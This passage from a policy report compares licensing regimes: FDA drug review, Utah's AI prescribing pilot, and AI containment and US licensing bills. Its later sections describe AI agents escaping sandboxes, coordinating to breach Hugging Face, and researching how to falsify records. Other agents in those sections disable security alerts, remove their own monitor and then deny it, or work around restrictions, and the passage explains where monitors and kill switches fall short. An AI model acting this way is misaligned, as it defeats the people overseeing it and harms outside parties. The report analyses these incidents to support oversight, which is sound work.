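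These schemes also burden patients who pose no danger. When the isotretinoin scheme changed its website in December 2021, many patients and pharmacists could not log in, and some people had to interrupt their treatment. In 2025, the FDA ended a similar scheme for the schizophrenia drug clozapine, which had required a blood test for each supply. The agency decided that the scheme was no longer necessary and that ending it would make the drug easier to get.

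A closed scheme can also protect the manufacturer from competition. Rivals need samples of a drug to develop a cheaper copy, and Mylan accused Celgene of using safety restrictions as an excuse for not selling it samples. Celgene paid $62 million to settle the case in 2019. That same year, Congress passed a law that lets companies sue for samples.

### Making old drugs prove that they work

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. The agency had to decide whether more than 3,400 of them worked, in a review called the Drug Efficacy Study Implementation. This review was the fullest audit of products already on sale among the cases here; the NRC's review of older reactors stopped after ten plants.

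The FDA had too few experts, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to make the first assessment. The academy organised 30 panels of specialists, who read the manufacturers' evidence, the medical literature and the FDA's files, and could rely on their own clinical judgement. For each claimed use, they graded a drug as effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. Other grades covered drugs that worked but had better alternatives, and combination drugs whose ingredients did not all contribute.

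The panels only advised FDA. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* explains that the agency reviewed their reports, published its own findings and offered manufacturers a chance to request a hearing before it withdrew approval. A company whose drug passed still had to get a new approval based on effectiveness.

The drugs had more than 16,000 claimed uses, according to *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016), which reproduces the FDA's answers to a congressional committee. By 1984, the FDA had found about 2,225 products effective for at least one use and 1,051 ineffective, and was still deciding on 167, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. About 30% of the drugs therefore lacked good evidence that they worked, although they had passed a government safety review and doctors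 had prescribed them for years.

Manufacturers resisted the review. Upjohn sued to keep selling Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics that the experts had judged no better than one of them alone, and more dangerous. It lost in a federal appeals court in 1970. Other companies demanded hearings, each of which could take years. In 1973, the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a company that had no adequate, well-controlled studies to present. The ruling kept the burden of proof on the manufacturer, whereas the NRC usually has to justify a new demand on a reactor it has already licensed.

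Public health groups also sued, because they thought the FDA was too slow. In 1972, a court ordered the agency to finish the review in about four years. The FDA issued its latest final decision on 27 May 2026, in a case dating from 1976 about tablets that combine oestrogen with a male hormone. It still lists five open proceedings. The drugs involved can stay on sale until their proceedings end, so a manufacturer with a weak drug had a strong reason to prolong its case.

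### The products that escaped

Many companies had copied approved drugs without applying to the FDA. The agency estimated that there were five identical or similar products for each one it had approved, so the 3,400 reviews affected about 17,000 others. It applied its findings to the copies instead of reviewing each separately, though it first had to find them. Karst reports that in 2016 the open proceedings still covered almost 250 listed products, only about 50 of which had FDA approval.

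The review did not cover drugs from before 1938, and some stayed on sale for decades without approval. The FDA first approved colchicine, an ancient treatment for gout, as a single-ingredient drug in 2009, after a company ran a proper trial showing that a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high dose and caused fewer side effects. The FDA gave the company a temporary monopoly and ordered unapproved versions off the market, and the price rose from about 9 cents a pill to almost $5. In total, patients paid far more in higher prices than the trial could have cost.

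### Deaths while waiting

Critics have long argued that the 1962 law kills people by delaying useful drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that new drug introductions had fallen from about 40 a year before the law to about 16 a year after it. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain from 1962 to 1971 and found that almost four times as many new drugs were available only in Britain as only in the United States.

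These numbers are weaker evidence of harm than they appear. The FDA's review found that about 30% of the older drugs lacked evidence of effectiveness, so some of the "missing" drugs would presumably have been useless. Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year, but it damaged some patients' eyes, and its manufacturer ended general sales in 1975. Safer drugs of the same type did save lives, however, and Americans waited years longer than Britons for some of them.

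A regulator also has a stronger incentive to avoid approving a dangerous drug than to avoid delaying a good one. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified and can hire lawyers, but nobody can identify the patients who would have lived if the regulator had approved a good drug sooner.

Congress has tried to correct this. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the agency has accepted deadlines in return. From 2001 to 2010, its typical review of a new drug took 322 days, compared with 366 in the European Union. Faster review brought the opposite complaint. Borchardt, in *Is the FDA's drug review process breaking down?*, reports that the FDA had withdrawn 11 drugs since 1997, and quotes the campaigner Sidney Wolfe, who blamed lower standards. The FDA blamed inappropriate prescribing. The withdrawals alone don't prove that standards fell, because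 a regulator that approves more drugs will withdraw more even if its standards stay the same. Wolfe's concern has stronger support from other researchers, who found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than others.

Faster review can save only part of the eight years, because trials take up most of that time. Companies also cause some of the delay. Of 302 new drugs submitted from 2000 to 2012, the FDA approved half at the first attempt. Drugs approved on a later attempt lost a median of 14 months, often because the company had tested the wrong dose or chosen a poor measure of benefit.

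Waiting for complete evidence is hard to defend when a disease is fatal and has no treatment, so the FDA can approve some drugs on early signs of benefit, on condition that the company finishes the proof later. Early approval works much better if the regulator can end it quickly. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in this way in 2011. The follow-up trial failed in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

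### An AI that prescribes acne cream

On 5 October 2026, Utah began staged permission for an AI that prescribes drugs. Nolla Health runs an app that examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about medical history and chooses a treatment. The app can prescribe only eight creams and gels, to adults with mild or moderate acne. The pilot excludes isotretinoin, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*.

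| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Every prescription, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | After that | A sample of at least 10%, after the AI has issued it |

Accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a second stage of 500 patients and a weekly sample in the third. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) says the second stage has 400 patients and the later checks are monthly.

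To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with the reviewing physicians at least 95% of the time. It must also never miss a "hard stop", a sign that the patient should not get the drug (Holland & Knight, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*, 2026). Pregnancy is one of the conditions that exclude a patient. Nolla must tell the state about any harm within 24 hours.

Utah has agreed not to enforce some of its licensing laws against Nolla for 12 months, but it has not legally approved the company's AI. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids Nolla to imply that the state endorses its technology or to use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. Federal law still applies, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked ASCO AI in Oncology whether the app is a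 medical device that needs FDA review.

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to an earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renewed existing prescriptions. The board complained that nobody had consulted it and argued that each renewal requires a new clinical judgement. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The state refused to suspend the pilot but removed two drugs from it. Nolla met the board before starting its own pilot, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

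### What 100 or 500 patients can show

The physicians might find no serious error in the first 100 patients, or in the first 500. For each case, the table gives the rule-of-three upper limit on the rate of serious errors, and the chance that an AI that makes a serious error with one patient in 1,000 would get the same result.

| Patients without a serious error | The error rate is probably below | Chance that the one-in-1,000 AI gets this far |
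|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

An error rate of 0.6% would mean 60 serious errors per 10,000 patients. This may be tolerable for creams whose side effects are mostly redness and peeling, especially since physicians can catch mistakes in the first stage before they reach patients. It would not be tolerable for isotretinoin. Utah asks for more evidence when the drugs are riskier. Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on 250 requests and then more than 99% on another 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

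How strict the requirement on hard stops is depends on how many patients have one. If only five of the first 100 do and the AI catches all five, it could still miss up to 45% of such patients in the long run, at 95% confidence. Nolla would need 59 of these patients without a miss to get that figure below 5%. The state could get this evidence sooner by testing the app on made-up patients who are pregnant or have another reason not to take the drug.

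The agreement target is also loose. An AI that disagrees with the physicians on five of 100 patients just passes, but its true rate of disagreement could be about 10%. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If the 96% applied to all those cases, clinicians could have disagreed with up to 400. It matters whether they preferred a slightly different cream or spotted a skin cancer. Agreement also doesn't show that patients get better, which a phase 3 trial would have to measure.

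In the last stage, a 10% sample would have only about a 27% chance of including at least one of three serious errors. The state would depend mostly on patients to notice and report errors outside the sample. Nolla already hopes to treat patients from the age of 13 and is exploring birth control, which carries different risks. A good record with acne cream would be weak evidence for either, much as a trial in adults with one disease doesn't prove that a drug is safe for children with another.

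## AI developers: what the containment failures of 2026 show about proof

Nolla's app may choose the wrong acne cream, but it does not try to get around the physician who checks it. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing got around the restrictions on their sandbox, an isolated environment that should keep a program from reaching anything outside it, and broke into another company's computers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since disclosed several more cases. The companies had decided for themselves how much containment was enough. They have now published some of the evidence that a licensing authority would want to see.

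### The July escape

The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent, a copy of a model working on its own task, had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in released products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that the agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible.

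The agents had access to a shared service for installing software, and they found flaws in it that let them exchange messages and reach the internet. They then looked for test material on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production servers, took login credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the agents also hacked four other services.

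The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that found the message board and 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents refused to take part. Most already had the right answer to their task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found it. Their attack did not raise their scores.

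OpenAI had several chances to stop them earlier.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how serious this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
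| 4 and 5 July | Agents overloaded the shared service, and responders found that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by AI agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and made the connection the next day |

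By 19 July the agents had been able to reach the internet for 11 days since the repair. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that Hugging Face had disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it.

Stopping the models also took time. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July it found another version still in use. A developer without a complete list of its running models cannot be sure it has stopped them all.

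OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from scores on its attempts) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold longer.

### The September gap

On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet again. It had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. When the search tool turned up nothing useful, the model found a misconfigured network service and used it to question a public chatbot.

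This time the monitoring worked. Clubic's *OpenAI coupe l’accès à Internet pour entraîner ses IA* reports that staff received a top-priority alert within 12 minutes of the chatbot's first reply, and that a reviewer acknowledged it three minutes later. But NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically as planned, which left staff unsure whether it should have stopped. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

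A month earlier, OpenAI had published a rule that required staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The September run continued for roughly two hours beyond that limit. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and abandoned training of the model that had got out.

### Anthropic's accidental connections

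Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. In these first cases, the models had an internet connection that nobody had meant to give them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access. One model attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, and another uploaded a malicious software package to a public library.

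The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic found them only after it began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, and it stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a wider search found four incidents in total, all in tests that the same partner had built. OpenAI has described a similar mistake at Irregular, one of its testing partners.

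Someone could have caught these mistakes in a minute by trying to open a public website from inside the test environment. A licence would have to require this check wherever the model runs, because a developer's secure sandbox does not contain a model that a contractor tests somewhere else.

Anthropic described a different problem on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one Claude model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip caused little trouble, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but suspended live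 internet access for all its internal evaluations.

### What OpenAI now offers as evidence

OpenAI has since rebuilt much of its containment.

| | Safeguard | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Training of the most capable models has no live internet access | Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to escape | Staff need some outside connections to run and monitor the work |
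| Tracking | Every research job has an identifier, and monitors review what the models do | The September alert and a replay of the July escape | Monitors rely partly on what a model writes while it reasons |
| Halt | A central service can cut off a job within 35 seconds | OpenAI's own figure | Someone or something must first decide to use it |

Models in training now practise on a stored copy of web pages, which OpenAI calls an offline world. Sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers separate the models from everything else. Clubic quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that full isolation would practically require research teams to live inside the data centres. OpenAI lets its researchers work remotely, so some connections remain.

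A service called Control Room combines the tracking and halt functions. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that a job must present its identifier each time it requests output from a model. If someone has cancelled the job, the model produces nothing more. The halt does not depend on the job's own code, and if Control Room fails, all requests are refused. OpenAI also continually checks for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. These checks should make it harder to overlook a version of a model, as OpenAI did in July.

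The 35 seconds start only when Control Room receives the order. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes to raise an alert after the monitors detect something worrying, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, the model can keep running for just over an hour. Stopping it by then would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but a rocket's safety system may have only seconds to act. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results for Control Room or figures on how often it has used the system.

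Anthropic has tried to remove the wait. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a detector that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is much faster, but it works only if the detector recognises the attempt.

OpenAI also requires an approved safety case for research jobs that involve agents, and a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to the public. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

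OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes block its own releases. In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and more willing to exceed its instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. But OpenAI both writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

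### What the escape tests found

During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack isolated copies of its research systems. The agents tried to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes. OpenAI gave them code and configuration details that an ordinary model in training might not have. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that in some tests, OpenAI assumed the inner protections had already failed and gave an agent full control of its host machine to see whether the outer protections would hold.

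The agents succeeded at all three goals. They found software flaws that nobody had known about, as well as mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training. The company said it had not found a route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

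This fairly narrow claim does not rule out escape routes that take a lot of work or that the monitors would notice too late. An authority could ask how much computing each successful escape needed, and whether the same team failed with the same resources after the repairs. Diario TI reports that outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes.

### The replay

OpenAI also replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

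The replay is useful evidence, but it partly tested the monitors on the same incident OpenAI had used to improve them. A recording also cannot show how live agents would have reacted. After losing one route, they might have tried another or written less about their plans. In July the agents discussed their attacks openly in their reasoning, which helped the monitors a great deal. METR found that some had researched how to falsify or delete their own records to fool the scoring program, and an operating record is much weaker evidence if the system can edit it.

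The September alert is a better test of detection because the model used a route that OpenAI had not prepared for, but it is only one case. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI has also tested its monitors on simulated incidents, including attempts by agents to switch the monitors off.

### When the system looks for a way out

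Engineers can measure how often a reactor's containment fails and expect a similar rate next month if conditions stay the same, because nothing in the reactor is searching for a loose seal. A capable AI agent can search for weaknesses in its containment, so the failure rate depends on how hard the agent tries, how many agents are trying, and what information they share.

Suppose a developer runs 2,995 agents one at a time and none escapes, so by the rule of three an agent's chance of escaping is probably below one in 1,000. It then runs 1,200 agents at once, roughly the number on the July message board. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one succeeds is

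1 − 0.999^1,200 ≈ 0.70.

If the 1,200 agents cannot communicate, one or two will probably get out. If they can, the first may tell the other 1,199 how it got out. The original test would then be accurate for a single agent but badly misleading for the group.

The same formula applies to one agent that makes 1,200 different attempts, but it understates the risk even then, because an agent can learn from each failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox. A newer model, designed to work for long periods, kept trying and found a way through in an hour. Thousands of clean runs with the earlier models would have shown mainly that those models gave up, not that the sandbox was secure.

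A more capable model may also find a gap that its predecessor could not have found with any amount of effort. Relying on the predecessor's test results is like relying on a reactor's leak test to show that its containment will hold in an accident far beyond the design pressure. Reactor operators can at least measure the pressure, but AI developers have no comparable measure of how strong a sandbox must be to hold a model they have not finished training.

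A long record without escapes can therefore justify wider permission for a drone operator, but not for an AI developer. The record may still help catch ordinary mistakes, such as an internet connection someone forgot to switch off.

### Sending a stronger model to look first

The best reply is that a developer can use equally capable or stronger models to look for gaps before the contained model finds them, put several independent barriers in place, and test again whenever something changes. Security engineers have long tested networks this way against human attackers, and nobody expects them to prove that a network has no flaws.

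The testing agents work only on escaping, whereas a model in training usually has another task, and the testing agents may know far more about the system than that model does. If they fail after a long and well-funded search, that is much stronger evidence of containment than a clean log from agents that were not trying to escape. OpenAI now requires such a search before each training run of its most capable models, according to Clubic.

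But a developer whose search finds ten flaws still doesn't know how many it missed. Reactor staff check their leak test by opening a small leak of known size, and a developer could plant known flaws in a copy of its sandbox and count how many the testers find. It could also estimate the total by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including 10 of the first team's 20. Since the second team found half of the first team's flaws, it seems to find about half of all the flaws, so the total is probably around 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain.

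That estimate will be too low if both teams tend to notice the same things, as two teams of the same model probably would. A second team from outside is better. METR and Redwood said in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

The September alert shows that a second layer can help when the first has failed. But a model that is better at hacking may get through several barriers at once, such as the sandbox and the network controls, as a flood could at the salmon farm. If it also stops writing down its plans, the monitors will have less evidence to work with.

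Retesting is harder to define because training changes the model continually, whereas a reactor's valves stay the same from one refuelling to the next. The strongest available testers may match the model in the first week of training but be weaker than it by the last. OpenAI therefore keeps testing and monitoring throughout the run. The monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce their output.

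Adversarial testing can therefore support only the limited claim that testers of a stated ability, with stated resources, could not escape containment unnoticed. This is much better than an assurance from the developer. The claim should expire when a more capable model arrives, just as the approval of an airliner's structure expires at the limit of the evidence about metal fatigue.

### Agents that need the outside world

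A developer can keep a model offline while training it, but an agent that books flights or repairs a company's software has to reach other people's systems. OpenAI's staff let models use the internet, the messaging service Slack, and the company's code, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company therefore relies more at this stage on monitoring and alignment, which means training a model to behave as its developers intend.

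The boundary is now a rule about what the agent may do, and the agent has to understand it, just as a driverless car has to understand traffic cones. Clubic reports that in early October, two OpenAI agents doing ordinary programming weakened the company's monitoring. One switched off alerts to the security team. The other removed its own monitor and then denied having done so. OpenAI concluded that both had taken routine instructions as permission. Neither agent had to escape from anything to do this, so even a perfect sandbox test would have missed the problem.

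OpenAI found that the safeguards in its released product, ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. An authority would need to know the rates with and without these safeguards, because a fall from 10% to 0.1% would still leave 1,000 cases in a million such tasks.

OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, so developers should release models to a few users first and watch them closely. When its long-running model misbehaved during limited use by staff, the company withdrew it, turned the failures into new tests, and restored access with better monitoring. Drug trials follow the same logic. This approach works best when early failures are small, but the July models did their damage before they had reached even limited release.

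OpenAI says it will keep training offline until better safeguards justify broader internet access. The company has not said what those safeguards would look like, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

### What outsiders could check

METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate the July attack. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the planned repairs. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the first transcripts, OpenAI gave them a fuller set.

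Companies had given METR access before. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes its pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For a review in March, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report.

In August, Anthropic published a longer report, which has 186 pages according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their developers' intentions was low. METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

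Anthropic left some examples out of the published report, and those examples led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that read only the published report would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring.

The review gives stronger assurance than a company's declaration, but METR depends on the company's cooperation and cannot stop a model from running. Bills prompted by the incidents would give government the power to do so. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is not asking for that power. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. In it, AISI offers to help companies develop better practices without making them mandatory.

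METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. A more capable model would weaken that argument even if the safeguards stayed just as good.

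## AI licensing: the bills, the proposals and United States practice in 2026

METR could call Anthropic's risk report inadequate, but no federal law requires a developer to convince METR or anyone else that it can contain a model before training or releasing it. Three bills in Congress would change this to different degrees, and the campaign group ControlAI has proposed a full licensing system. The Trump administration says it does not license AI, yet in June 2026 it made Anthropic withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back others.

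| Proposal or measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a developer must do about containment |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's plan | A campaign group's proposal | Prove it beforehand, at least on paper |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | In a Senate committee | Submit to government tests, which have no pass mark |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees | Report on it and, if very large, let outsiders review it |
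| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Maintain a way to halt the system |
| June executive order | In force, but its framework is secret | Nothing mandatory |
| September accord | Voluntary, with a first deadline of 31 December | Hire an outside auditor |

If Congress doesn't pass the bills before 3 January 2027, they will lapse and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, but that their plans for AI are still unclear.

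### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* is the proposal closest to the permits in earlier sections. It would create an independent federal agency, funded by fees from the companies it regulates, to issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who would need it | What the applicant would have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers who use more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train a model | A detailed plan for managing the risks, including how to shut the model down |
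| Compute | Data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second | Hardware tracking and identity checks on customers |
| Application | Developers who build products on a licensed model | The product's purpose and the sector it is for |

A data centre at the compute threshold of 10^17 operations a second would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach the training threshold of 10^25 operations. The agency would therefore know about most large collections of chips before anyone could use them to train a dangerous model. But about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach the compute threshold at full speed, so some universities might need a licence too.

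ControlAI would also ban certain capabilities in models of any size. One ban covers "environmental breakout", in which a model escapes its designated environment or gets outside access that the regulator considers unsafe, even with the developer's permission. Another would stop AI systems from improving other AI systems, although OpenAI already uses agents for its own programming. In an international version of the plan, the regulator could prosecute a developer that broke these bans and delete its systems.

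The plan puts the burden of proof on the developer, who would need a safety case for any dangerous capability. But it sets no acceptable failure rate and does not describe a test of containment. A regulator given only a plan would have the same difficulty as the British officials who approved the Airspeeder drone from its paperwork.

### A test that nobody can fail

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over their code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

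The department would test how likely each model is to escape control or deceive its developers, then give the developer a report. The department could recommend ways to contain the model, but the bill does not require the developer to follow them or allow the department to refuse a release because of a bad result. The bill also does not specify whether a developer must wait for the tests to finish before releasing a model. If the department decided that taking part required waiting, it could delay a release just by testing slowly.

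Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that the duty to provide information, backed by fines, already amounts to regulation in practice and would lead to more regulation. The bill does prepare for that, since it would require the department to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements, within 360 days. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

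### Licensing the inspectors

The *FRONTIER Act* would license the people who check AI developers, but not the models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. A developer's duties would depend on its size, and larger developers would also have to meet the requirements for smaller ones.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
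|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report by the time of each release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety at least every six months |

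A large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without registering and paying a fee. Registration could count as a licence under the broad American definition. But the form covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so it gives the government no safety grounds for refusing registration.

The verifier would do the substantive checking, with access to unredacted records. Its review would also cover the developer's internal use of its models, which matters because OpenAI had not released some of the agents behind the July attack. The verifier would send its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time. It could recommend changes but not block a release.

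The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For example, a model might bring $50 billion in benefits but have a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is 0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion, so the model could pass. A verifier might give more weight to the disaster, but the definition does not require it. By contrast, the limits on public risk from a rocket launch do not loosen when the payload is more valuable.

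The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending or restricting a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within another 30 days. The government would bear the burden of proof. A final order would need written reasons and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings. Violators could face fines of up to $10 million a day, and people who deliberately defied an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

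LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The main dispute is over the bill's ban on states imposing their own duties on developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand.

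### A switch that must exist

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require a company to maintain the ability to stop a system's output, cut off users and shut the system down. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

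The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules. It would have to consider graded measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or returning customers to an earlier version. These could matter a great deal to a hospital or power company that depended on the system. Anadolu explains that the AI company would operate the switch itself and that the department would have no direct access to the company's servers.

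The department could issue an order only after one of these things had happened outside structured testing:

- the system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down;
- it did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- it hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

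A company would have 15 days to report such an incident. It could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

The bill does not require a company to demonstrate its switch before releasing a system, and it sets no time limit for stopping the system. The department could add both requirements in its rules. Requiring a test would not be unusual, since drone operators in the EU must test the means of ending a flight even at the lowest level of containment.

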